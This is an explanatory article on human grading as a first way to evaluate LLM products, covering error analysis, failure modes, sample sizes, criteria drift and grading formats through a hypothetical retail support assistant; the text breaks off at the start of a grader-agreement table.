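# Human grading as the first way to evaluate an AI system, and what it costs

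## What human grading is and when it is the only option

Human grading is a way of evaluating an AI system in which people, called graders, read its outputs and judge how good they are. Teams that build products on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often start with human grading, and many keep some of it after launch. It is slow and expensive, and graders disagree. Teams use it anyway because automated methods depend on materials that a new project does not have yet.

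Suppose a retailer is building an assistant to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds. The developers have picked a language model, written instructions for it and connected it to the order database, and the assistant writes fluent replies. No customer has used it yet, so the developers have no complaints, ratings or logs to learn from, and nobody has written down what a good reply to an angry customer looks like. If a developer now changes one sentence in the instructions, the team needs a way to tell whether the assistant got better or worse.

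### The basic terms

*AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar's guide based on their course for engineers and product managers, defines evaluation as the systematic measurement of quality. Each evaluation checks one behaviour on relevant examples. For an assistant that cancels orders, one evaluation might check that it picked the right order, and another that it waited for the cancellation to go through before confirming it to the customer.

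To check the waiting, a grader needs the trace, which is the full record of one run of the system, from the user's request through every intermediate step to the final output. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking assistant that ends by saying it has booked the flight. That message doesn't prove that the reservation exists in the airline's database.

An evaluation dataset is a fixed set of inputs, together with what is needed to grade the outputs. For an input such as "When will my parcel arrive?", that can be a reference answer, meaning an example of a correct response. An angry message about a broken kettle has many acceptable replies, so a rubric, a written list of criteria, is more useful than a single reference answer. Because the dataset stays fixed, developers can run the system on it before and after a change and compare the results.

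### Three kinds of grading

Anthropic distinguishes grading by code, by a language model and by people. For a new project, the most important difference is what each method requires before grading can begin.

| Kind of grading | How it works | What it needs first | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code check | A program tests the output or the final state of a database | A rule that separates right from wrong | Rejects good answers that the rule's author did not foresee |
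| LLM judge | A language model grades another system's outputs | Criteria in words, and human labels to show whether its verdicts are right | Verdicts vary from run to run and can be wrong |
| Human grading | A person reads the output or the whole trace | Outputs to read, and enough knowledge of the task to judge them | Slow, expensive and not always consistent |

Human grading has the fewest requirements of any evaluation method. A grader can start with a rough idea of what the customer wanted and refine it while reading the system's outputs.

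### Why the automated methods have to wait

A code check needs a rule, and there isn't one for much of what the retailer cares about. A program can confirm that a refund stayed under a limit, but not that a reply was clear or that it didn't talk down to the customer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You're Skimping On* gives two more questions that simple code can't answer: whether a summary is faithful to the article, and whether a reply avoids slang. Often the team has not agreed on what counts as a fault before anyone writes code. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), a study of product teams at Microsoft, one interviewee said that the hardest question had been "What is a bug?" and that the team had argued about it many times.

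Even a well-made grading rule can score an unexpected answer wrongly. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task under a public benchmark's written rule because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy. The loophole would have given the user a better result, but someone had to read the run to notice this.

The developers could prompt an LLM judge on the first day, but they would have no reason to trust its scores. The judge needs criteria, and Husain and Shankar advise against writing a detailed rubric before reading outputs, partly because reviewers change their minds about what is good as they read (criteria drift). The judge's scores also need to be checked against human verdicts. Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 outputs with expert labels for every failure mode, meaning each specific, recurring way the system goes wrong. A team that hasn't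 read any outputs has neither a list of failure modes nor the labels. Today's models might grade many support replies correctly without any of this, but the retailer could only find that out by having people grade the same replies.

A public benchmark can help the retailer choose which model to start from, but it doesn't test whether the assistant follows the retailer's own policies. τ-Bench, as Anthropic describes it, simulates conversations in retail support and airline booking, but it tests a model against the benchmark's own policies and databases. A model can also score well on benchmarks and still do disappointing work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.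 *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains this partly by the fact that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade.

That leaves the behaviour of real users, which many teams rely on. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools). Fifteen had no benchmark set of their own and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which two groups of users get different versions. The retailer has no users to split into groups. Having users doesn't always solve the problem either. One team, whose AI agent handled insurance work, learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

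So the developers read. MIT Sloan Management Review sets out the usual procedure:

1. Since there are no real inputs, have a language model write some, including incomplete and irrelevant ones, and check that they are plausible.
2. Run each input through the application.
3. Read every output, note the errors and correct the answer where necessary. End users, or someone who can speak for them, should have a central part in this.

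The other methods were ruled out for lack of materials that human grading produces. The corrected answers become reference answers, and together with the inputs they form the first evaluation dataset. The list of errors suggests which code checks to write and what an LLM judge should look for.

Human grading is the only option when no rule captures the quality in question, no human labels exist to test an automated judge, no existing dataset covers the same task, and no users are generating evidence. If any one of these conditions doesn't hold, the team has alternatives for at least part of the work.

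### Where people are not the only option

Software is the clearest exception, because tests can check code automatically, and a team can often write them before the AI system has produced anything. Pan and colleagues found that coding agents were among the few cases they studied that had this kind of fast automatic verification. The tests still need care. Anthropic mentions tasks in the benchmark Terminal-Bench that asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests looked in one particular place, so an agent could write a good script and still fail.

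Questions with one exact answer are another exception. A program can check the assistant's answer to a multiple-choice question, or the figure it gives for a company's reported quarterly revenue, against the correct value. A program can also check constraints that the team knows in advance. If the instructions forbid the assistant to send web links or email addresses, a few lines of code will find any it sends.

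Most products mix both kinds of requirement. Anthropic sketches an evaluation for a support agent that handles a refund. Code can check that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less, closed the ticket and finished within ten turns. An LLM judge with a rubric grades empathy and the clarity of the explanation. The retailer could have the code checks running before anyone reads a reply, and asking human graders to check those points would waste their time. Nahar and colleagues saw some teams use LLM judges to check the syntax of generated code, which an ordinary program does better.

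### How common manual evaluation is

In *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, Yaron (2026) presented a survey of 1,048 engineers, founders and others who build with AI. Manual review and "vibe checks" (informal looks at the output) were the most common evaluation method, at 61%, followed by LLM judges (41%), unit or integration tests (36%), fixed test sets (27%) and public benchmarks (13%). There was no formal process for 11%. According to Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, respondents answered between 16 May and 15 June 2026, and the percentages are shares of those who answered each question. About 68% of respondents worked at organisations with fewer than 100 people, so the figures are less representative of large companies.

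LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, puts human review at 59.8% and LLM judges at 53.3% in its *State of Agent Engineering*. Pan and colleagues report 74% for human evaluation, 52% for LLM judges and 42% for rule-based checks. Their figures need more caution because only 31 respondents answered the question, so 74% is about 23 people. Respondents could also select several methods, so their answers can't show that 74% "depend primarily" on human evaluation, as the paper's abstract says. The human evaluation category also includes operators and end users who verify outputs while the system is in use, which is as much a safeguard as an evaluation.

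These surveys record only who uses a method, not how much of the evaluation people do or how well they do it.

### What practitioners say they do

Interviews are more informative for that. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 for *Results-Actionability Gap*, a study for the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026. The practitioners worked in fields such as healthcare, law and education, at organisations from startups to Fortune 500 companies. Most built on existing models and did not train their own.

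Twelve of the 19 participants began with vibe checks, which one called "irreplaceable, they are the first line of evaluation". Few could say exactly what their checks involved, but some were methodical. A designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, judged whether each reply sounded like the character when spoken aloud, and entered a mark out of ten in a large spreadsheet. A data scientist first prompted the model by hand to work out what to look for, then generated a bigger batch of outputs under different settings for users to rate. Fifteen participants consulted domain experts, and 17 collected feedback from users. Thirteen had tried automated tests, but only three were actively using LLM judges. One participant described standard benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for their product.

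Of the 19, 17 had evaluation results but did not know what to change, which is the difficulty in the paper's title. Some results were too vague. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronising, which was useful to know, but the team couldn't tell from this whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the persona. Other results were precise numbers with no visible cause. A poor score might come from the instructions, the model, its settings, the search component that supplies it with documents, or a combination of these. One participant asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness, meaning how far answers rest on the retrieved documents, and the only answer was that they would watch for trends.

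Van der Maden and colleagues conclude that vibe checks and similar interpretive methods may be necessary adaptations to LLMs, whereas earlier researchers had seen them as a stopgap until better metrics arrived. They argue this because general-purpose models are used in specific contexts, outputs vary and often have no single correct version, and familiar metrics give little guidance on what to fix. The argument is convincing for a team in the retailer's position but weaker for mature products. The evidence is what people said about their own work, and nobody tested whether vibe checks caught the faults that mattered. Vague impressions were also one cause of the gap between results and improvements. Finally, 11 participants were trying to make their informal checks more systematic, which suggests that they did not want to keep using them as they were.

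Nahar and colleagues studied Microsoft, a large company with far more infrastructure. They interviewed 26 people and then surveyed developers, emailing 12,878 people and receiving 332 responses, of which 182 concerned LLM components. Because so few replied, those who answered may not be typical. Roughly half of respondents had adopted LLM judges, but 65.6% reported that evaluations using LLMs were unreliable. Some teams let a judge make a first pass and had people verify its verdicts.

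In the survey by Nahar and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents mentioned spending manual effort. The figure doesn't measure how much effort each of them spent, but Van der Maden and colleagues cite it for the claim that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing. Nahar and colleagues also list 36.3% beside the complaint that teams lack proper evaluation mechanisms, whereas Van der Maden and colleagues write in the same passage that only 36.3% of teams have them.

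### Human judgement as a baseline

Human judgement is usually the first evaluation method a team uses and the baseline for later ones. Descript, whose agent helps people edit videos, started with manual grading and moved to LLM judges. Anthropic notes that the product team defined the criteria and that people still check the judges periodically. In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, every team with an LLM judge also kept human review. The judge rated its confidence in each response, experts reviewed those with low confidence, and people checked a random sample of the rest.

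Human graders can still be wrong. Nahar and colleagues warn that they bring their own inconsistencies and biases, and the CHI interviews include good examples. The developers of the chatbot that one user found patronising had tested it themselves and noticed nothing wrong. At another company, technical staff saw an assistant do something only loosely related to the request and took it for a bug, but the user was delighted and said it had done just what they wanted. An LLM judge that agreed perfectly with either group of developers would have made the same mistake.

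## Reading the first outputs and deciding what counts as good

The retailer's developers can work out what a good reply is by reading traces, noting what is wrong with each one and sorting the notes into failure modes. Practitioners call this error analysis. It comes from grounded theory, a qualitative research method that Glaser and Strauss introduced in 1967, in which researchers build categories from what they observe rather than choosing them in advance. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the stages in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*. The researcher first attaches short descriptive labels to each document (open coding), then links the labels across documents and groups them into categories (axial coding). The work stops when new documents add nothing to the categories, a point called saturation.

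Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, adapt this for product teams. A team collects traces, writes notes on them, groups the notes and counts how many fall in each group. It then reviews more traces until it reaches saturation.

### Getting traces to read

A team with users can start with a random sample of their conversations. If the sample contains few problems, *AI Evals* recommends writing queries to test the system's instructions.

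A team without users has to invent its inputs, and even a team with real conversations nearby may not be able to use them. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teaching staff. The university's teaching centre held such consultations every day, but the developers decided not to record them because recording would have required consent and might have discouraged people from coming. They staged conversations with four volunteers instead, but the transcripts were full of hesitations and didn't resemble what people type to a chatbot. Finally, the team built a simulated teacher that asked questions in text, and 18 experts answered it in more than 130 dialogues. An LLM judge rated the simulated questions good to excellent, but the team had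 written the judge's criteria, so the rating was weak evidence that real teachers would ask the same things.

The sample also needs variety. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends varying the type of task, the length of the run and the tools involved, and including runs that seemed to succeed but whose results nobody verified. If the retailer's developers read only the runs that ended in an error message, they would miss cases where the assistant confirmed a refund that had not gone through.

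### Writing the notes

The grader, ideally someone who knows the subject, reads each trace from the first request to the end and writes a free-form note about anything that makes the product less useful, including missing features. *AI Evals* describes a support agent that tells a customer an order has shipped but provides no tracking link. The grader should record this even if the agent has no way of fetching the link. Husain and Shankar advise diagnosing causes later, because they have found that graders then write better notes and get through more traces.

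Several things often go wrong in one trace. Husain and Shankar suggest that beginners note the first failure, since later ones may follow from it. Researchers who study agents apply a stricter version of this rule. For *AgentRx* (2026), annotators recorded every failure with its step number, a short description and a reason, and then marked the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. To find that failure, Jarmak proposes asking whether the later failure could still have happened in the same way if this step had been correct and everything before it had stayed the same. If not, the step is a plausible cause. If so, it is probably a symptom, or the trace doesn't contain enough information to decide.

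The decisive step is hard to find. Jarmak cites 2025 tests on expert-annotated logs from 127 systems in which several agents passed work to each other. The best automated method found the decisive step in only 14.2% of cases, though current models may do better. But for a first reading of a support assistant, the retailer doesn't need this much precision and can just note the first thing a customer would have minded.

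### From notes to failure modes

Suppose that one of the retailer's developers reads 30 traces and finds nothing wrong with 14 of them. The notes on the other 16 include these:

- Trace 2: Says the parcel has shipped. No tracking link.
- Trace 5: Customer has two open orders. Gives the delivery date of the wrong one.
- Trace 7: Promises the refund within 24 hours. Our policy is five working days.
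- Trace 11: Broken kettle, furious customer. Asks for the order number, which is in her first message.
- Trace 16: Asks for a photo of the damage. He had already attached one.
- Trace 19: Says the refund has gone through. The refund request came back with an error.
- Trace 23: Refunds the wrong order, then quotes the wrong amount.

The developer first groups traces 7 and 19 as "wrong information about refunds", but then separates them because the team has to check the reply against the refund policy to catch the false promise and against the database to catch the false confirmation. Trace 23 contains two errors, but the developer enters it in the table once because the wrong order led to the wrong amount.

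| Failure mode | Traces (of 30) | Notes above | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for something the customer has already provided | 5 | 11, 16 | Change the instructions, then reread |
| Picks the wrong order | 4 | 5, 23 | Make the assistant ask when there are several |
| Gives no tracking link | 4 | 2 | Build the missing feature |
| Promises a refund sooner than the policy allows | 2 | 7 | Add the time limit to the instructions |
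| Reports a failed refund as complete | 1 | 19 | Write a code check against the database |

The counts help the team decide what to do first, but they don't settle it. One customer who waits for money that will never arrive may matter more than five who have to repeat themselves. The tracking link needs a new feature and probably doesn't need an evaluator.

Jarmak suggests sorting problems into roughly five to ten groups and separating those that need different measurements or repairs. A label such as "reasoning failure" is too broad to show which part of the system to look at. Husain and Shankar consider this sorting, called axial coding, the most important step, and say an LLM can help with it.

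Jarmak's experience is a reason to read the outputs rather than borrow a published list of failure modes. An early list for one of her projects left out the failures that turned out to dominate its traces, and she arrived at a usable version, the third, by annotating the project's own runs. This is only one case, and the published data don't include the annotations, so nobody can recount them.

### How many traces are enough

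In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar recommend that the grader annotate at least 30 traces unaided, because early suggestions from a model can bias their judgement. A coding agent can then search the rest of a varied pool of about 100 traces for similar failures, and the grader accepts or rejects each suggestion. The team should continue past 100 as long as new traces reveal new failure modes or change the existing ones.

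The two practitioners base these recommended numbers on what they have seen while teaching and consulting. Nobody has measured whether 30 is better than 20 or 50. Orosz and Husain earlier recommended starting with at least 100 traces, which Jarmak calls "an unmeasured protocol choice".

A team can calculate how likely a random sample of traces is to contain no examples of a failure. If the failure occurs in a share *p* of all traces, the probability that *n* random traces are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure in 3% of traces, that probability is about 40% after 30 traces (0.97³⁰) and about 5% after 100.

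| Share of traces with the failure | Chance of missing it in 30 | Chance of missing it in 100 | Traces needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 3% | 40% | 5% | 99 |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 299 |

Thirty traces are therefore enough to find the common problems but far too few to find the rare ones. If the retailer's assistant had ten failure modes, each appearing in 3% of traces, the developer would miss about four of them on average after reading 30 traces. Reading 100 traces would reduce that average to about 0.5.

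The formula assumes that the traces are a random sample and that the grader notices the failure every time. Real error analysis departs from both assumptions:

- If the grader records only the first failure in each trace, failures that tend to come later are harder to find. A failure in 3% of traces that is hidden behind an earlier one half of the time behaves like a failure at 1.5%, and the chance of missing it in 100 traces rises from 5% to 22%.
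- A single occurrence can look like an accident. The chance of seeing a 3% failure fewer than twice in 100 traces is about 19%.
- A sample chosen for variety may turn up rare kinds of request sooner, but its counts no longer show how often each failure happens in use.

The figure for 100 traces also applies only if someone looks for new problems in all 100. An agent that searches the last 70 for failures the developer has already described will find more examples of those, but it may miss a kind of failure that was absent from the first 30. The chance of missing such a failure stays closer to 40%.

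Saturation has the same weakness. Finding nothing new in the last 20 traces is poor evidence that the list of failures is complete, because a still-unseen failure that occurs in 3% of traces has a 54% chance of not appearing in those 20. Even when the list is complete, 100 traces are too few to estimate how often the rarer failures occur. Jarmak recommends using the first reading to find categories and drawing a separate sample to measure their rates.

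Automation may make much larger samples practical. Lu and colleagues built AutoTraceGT, a set of LLM agents that carries out the coding stages until two rounds in a row add almost no new categories. They used another LLM to match its categories against lists human experts had made from about 500 traces in each of three test environments. The system recovered 74%, 75% and 91% of the human failure modes and also produced categories the experts didn't have, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out. In two of the three environments, however, nearly 40% of its categories matched nothing on the human list. Some of these are real discoveries, but the comparison doesn't measure how many. The experiment used GPT-5-mini, a small model by current standards, so the results probably underestimate what automated coding can do now. A person still has to decide whether a pattern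 in the traces is a fault.

### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often don't recognize a fault on sight. The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create automated checks, and asked nine industry practitioners who had already built LLM products to try it while thinking aloud.

The task was to check the work of GPT-3.5-Turbo on 100 tweets. The model had to name up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each tweet, describe each in a sentence and leave out hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes, and the work went roughly like this:

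1. The participant looked over the outputs and then chose how to get criteria. GPT-4 could suggest some, the participant could write them, or the participant could grade a few outputs first.
2. The participant edited the list. GPT-4 then wrote several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge.
3. Meanwhile the participant marked outputs as good or bad. Some stopped after ten, and others went on for up to ten minutes.
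4. For each criterion, EvalGen selected the candidate check that best matched the participant's marks and showed how well they agreed.

Only two participants chose to grade first. While grading, one of them discovered rules that were not in the model's instructions. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before anything else.

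Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require this only of most names. Two participants who had approved what looked like the same criterion also disagreed about hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one didn't want Nike in the answer at all, while the other accepted it without the hash sign.

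People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they felt the checks agreed with their grades. The nine ratings were 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. A better model for writing the checks would not have resolved that uncertainty, although some of the code checks also failed to match what participants meant.

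The study is small, and its participants graded tweets for a product that wasn't theirs. Someone who has handled refund complaints for ten years may have firmer standards from the start. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never settle completely, though a 40-minute session is too short to test this. They compare graders to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive.

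### Why a rubric written in advance goes wrong

Suppose the retailer had written its rubric before reading any conversations, and required only that the reply answer the question and follow the refund policy. A grader then reads a conversation in which the assistant correctly passes an angry customer to a human colleague, but only after asking six questions that the colleague will ask again. The conversation meets both requirements. *AI Evals* warns that graders with a detailed rubric can focus so hard on the listed items that they overlook everything else, so the retailer may not notice for a long time that its rubric misses the repeated questions.

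If the meaning of an existing criterion shifts during grading, for example from "proper nouns only" to "mostly proper nouns", the early and late grades follow different standards, and a difference in scores between two versions of the system may come from the grader. One EvalGen participant twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, despite believing it was fine, which made the labels consistent but wrong.

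Teachers have the same problem with exam papers, and Shankar and colleagues suggest the same remedy, regrading earlier work after changing the rubric. Jarmak adds that teams should keep the original annotations so that the change stays visible. If they redefine a category, they should also retest any LLM judge for that category.

Some revisions make the criteria worse. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule did so after seeing what the model produced, and a team can lower its standards in this way without noticing. *EvalAssist* (2025), a report on a tool for building LLM judges, describes some users who wrote criteria that fitted a single example too closely, and others who wrote criteria so vague that the judge had to infer what they meant. Before the retailer changes a criterion because of one trace, someone should ask whether a customer would agree with the change, and whether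 it makes sense for the next ten traces.

### What later studies add

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in different tasks. Twelve people with experience of LLM judges spent 25 minutes refining the scores that a model had given to patients, essays, products or job applicants. They worked out their criteria gradually as they looked at the records, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. The research team included several of the EvalGen researchers, so this is not a fully independent confirmation.

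The university chatbot project is a more independent case, with more mixed results. Its developers first wrote criteria from online guides to good teaching advice and found them too generic. They then held three workshops, each with two experts, who compared the chatbot's replies with an LLM judge's scores. The experts disagreed with some scores and clarified wording, adjusted scales and added context, but they didn't restructure the criteria. Szymanski and colleagues say the experts kept to small edits because they couldn't see how a change would affect the judge's scores, so the small edits don't show that the draft was nearly right. This suggests that how much people revise criteria depends on how easily they can try out a new version.

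Some apparent drift is just inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The participants didn't know that one idea appeared in both rounds. Its average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance. Individual ratings moved much more. Reliability between the rounds was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings, and one person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could confidently call it a real change of view. The weight that participants gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed about the same, so the paper's title is stronger than its evidence for a common shift in standards. One grader's change of mind about one trace is therefore not yet a reason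 for the retailer to rewrite the rubric.

A much larger dataset does show a common shift in how people grade. On the public website Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

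Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to people getting used to better models and becoming harder to satisfy. They also tested several other explanations. The rise remained almost as steep when they controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. It also appeared when they followed the same voters over time, using a code derived from the network address to identify them. The log doesn't contain the prompts themselves, so they couldn't rule out every change in what people asked.

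Voters' choices between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change, while the share of "both are bad" votes kept rising. This qualifies the EvalGen finding. People's judgements of whether an output is good enough can drift while their pairwise comparisons, or judgements of which of two outputs for the same input is better, stay steady. The drift in the Arena votes was also slower than in the EvalGen sessions. The Arena log records votes without reasons, so we can't tell whether people adopted new criteria or applied the old ones more strictly.

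A team can measure this drift if it keeps some old outputs unchanged. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly shift from votes on other models and subtracted it from each model's own results, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The retailer could do something similar by mixing a few dozen old replies, unmarked, into each later round of grading. If their pass rate has fallen, the graders have become stricter, and a lower score for the new version may not mean the assistant is worse.

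### Whether to write evaluations first

In January 2026, Anthropic recommended eval-driven development, in which a team writes evaluations for the abilities it is planning and then improves the agent until it passes them. This order seems odd if people discover their criteria by reading outputs, because the team writes the evaluations before there are any to read.

Anthropic gives several reasons for writing evaluations early. Two engineers can read the same specification and reach different conclusions about how the system should treat an unusual case, and writing a test forces them to agree. Anthropic also builds features that depend on future models. When a new model comes out, the team can quickly check whether it makes such a feature work by running an evaluation that the current model mostly fails. A team that waits too long may have to infer its success criteria from a live product.

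In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no". They argue that ordinary software fails in fairly predictable ways, but an LLM can fail in so many ways that a team can't anticipate which ones will matter. The team then spends time on metrics that have no effect on quality. They recommend writing evaluators for errors the team has discovered. They make an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like, such as "never mention competitors".

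In practice the two sides disagree less than this suggests. For a first evaluation dataset, Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It advises teams to start with what they already check by hand before each release and, if the product is live, to go through the bug tracker and support queue. These steps require someone to have already used the system and noticed what went wrong. For its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic started with feedback from employees and outside users and added evaluations later.

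Both also want people to keep reading transcripts after the evaluations are built. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After these faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

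The two sides still disagree partly because they mean different things by "writing an evaluation". Anthropic starts from a task with a defined outcome. Before the assistant exists, the retailer can require that a customer who returns a 40-euro kettle gets exactly one refund of 40 euros. Husain and Shankar object to writing evaluators for imagined failures, and no one at the retailer would have imagined an assistant that asks for a photo it has already received.

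The EvalGen sessions support both positions to some extent. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the criteria GPT-4 suggested from the instructions alone reflected what they wanted, which suggests that a list written in advance can be a good start. But five of the nine wanted to add to their criteria after grading some outputs.

Neither Anthropic nor Husain and Shankar compare teams that worked in the two orders, so the choice depends on how well a team can describe success beforehand. Anthropic's approach is clearly better for an ability the system doesn't have yet, because there are no relevant outputs to learn from. The case for reading outputs first is stronger for tone, clarity or tact. The retailer would do better to write its rubric for replies to angry customers after someone has read 30 of them.

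## Turning judgements into scores, and how many are needed

The retailer's developers now have a list of failure modes and the beginnings of a rubric. To find out whether a new version of the assistant is better than the old one, they also need a score. They have to choose a format for the graders' judgements and work out how far they can trust the resulting number.

### Five ways to grade one reply

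Suppose a customer writes that her new 40-euro kettle arrived with a cracked base. She attaches a photo and asks for her money back. The assistant apologises and refunds 40 euros, which is correct. It also promises that the money will arrive within 24 hours, although the policy is five working days, and asks for the photo she has already sent.

| Format | What the grader does with this reply | Score over many replies | What the score hides | When it suits early work |
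|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fails it | Share of replies that pass | How bad a failed reply is, and why it failed | From the start, with a short note on each failure |
| 1-to-5 scale | Gives it perhaps a 3 | Average rating | Whether a 3 means one serious fault or several small ones | When quality comes in degrees and the team has an example reply for each point |
| Pairwise comparison | Says whether it is better than another version's reply to the same message | Share of comparisons each version wins | Whether either reply is good enough to send | When choosing between two versions, especially for tone |
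| Marked error spans | Marks the 24-hour promise as a major error and the photo request as a minor one | Penalty points per reply | Faults that belong to no particular words, such as missing information | When outputs are long and developers need to see where they go wrong |
| Weighted rubric | Checks each criterion separately | Share of the available points earned | A serious failure among many small successes | After error analysis has shown which criteria matter |

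Translation evaluations often use error spans. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), the grader marks each faulty stretch of text and records the error's type and severity. A common weighting gives one penalty point for a minor error and five for a major one, so the kettle reply would get 6 points. The total depends heavily on these weights, which make five trivial slips count as much as one false promise about money. ESA (Error Span Annotation) is quicker because graders don't classify the errors. They mark spans and severities, then give the whole text a score from 0 to 100.

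A weighted rubric works the other way round and awards points for what the reply gets right:

score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

Say the retailer gives 5 points for refunding the right amount, 4 for quoting the right waiting time, 2 for not asking for something the customer has already sent, and 2 for acknowledging the problem. The kettle reply earns 7 of 13 points, or 54%. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in a benchmark of 200 professional tasks in which AI agents produce reports, spreadsheets and other files. Professionals wrote 14,284 pass-or-fail criteria for it, about 71 per task, with weights from 1 to 5.

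Husain and Shankar discourage complicated weighted scores. A team can feel good about a rise from 3.2 to 3.7 without knowing what improved for users. They prefer the pass-all rate, the share of outputs that pass every check. Singh and colleagues rejected that measure for MKA because missing one minor criterion would fail an entire task.

The length of the rubric explains much of this disagreement. If an output has a 99% chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, it has a 95% chance of passing all the checks in a rubric of five, but only a 49% chance in a rubric of 70. The retailer has about five failure modes to check, so a pass-all rate would work well, as long as the developers can also see the pass rate for each check.

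### Pass or fail, or a scale

Researchers have no standard format for grading. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people graded longer generated texts. Yes-or-no judgements appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons and Likert scales (short rows of ordered answers) in 22% each, and numeric scales in 21%.

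Husain and Shankar recommend that product teams grade pass/fail. In *AI Evals* they argue that graders draw the line between a 3 and a 4 in different places and often pick a middle value to avoid a hard decision. Pass/fail grading makes them decide and takes less time. A team that wants to see gradual progress can split the judgement into smaller checks, for instance by recording that a reply contained four of the five expected facts.

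Graders have trouble repeating exact ratings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same rating for overall similarity in only 16 of 24 repeats. But their ratings never changed by more than one point, so the scale still separated very similar pairs from very different ones.

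Pass/fail grading can hide improvements. A reply that goes from insulting to unhelpful fails both times, so the pass rate doesn't change. Husain and Shankar also say that scales need larger samples to detect a difference, which is doubtful. If ratings follow a bell curve and reflect real differences in quality, turning them into pass/fail by cutting the scale in the middle loses information, and a team needs about 57% more outputs to detect the same small improvement. A scale loses this advantage only if graders are much less consistent with it than with pass/fail.

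Yes-or-no questions can also be hard to answer consistently. *VideoWeaver* (2026), a study of AI systems that make long videos, uses yes-or-no labels to diagnose faults and human rankings to compare the finished systems. Three graders all gave the same label in 67% of cases, so pairs of graders agreed about 78% of the time on average.

The best format depends partly on the quality being graded. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) tried several formats in a pilot study. It chose a yes-or-no question for whether a reply was reasonable, because it concluded that graders who see reasonableness as a yes-or-no matter give noisy answers when asked which of two reasonable replies is more reasonable. For style, it chose three levels because participants found five confusing.

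For the retailer, pass/fail grading is the better starting point for promises, refunds and repeated questions, where the developers can define a failure. Pairwise comparison is better for judging whether a rewritten apology sounds warmer.

### Measuring agreement

If two graders would give the same reply different labels, the score depends on who happened to grade it. To check this, the retailer has two people grade the same 100 replies independently:

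| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
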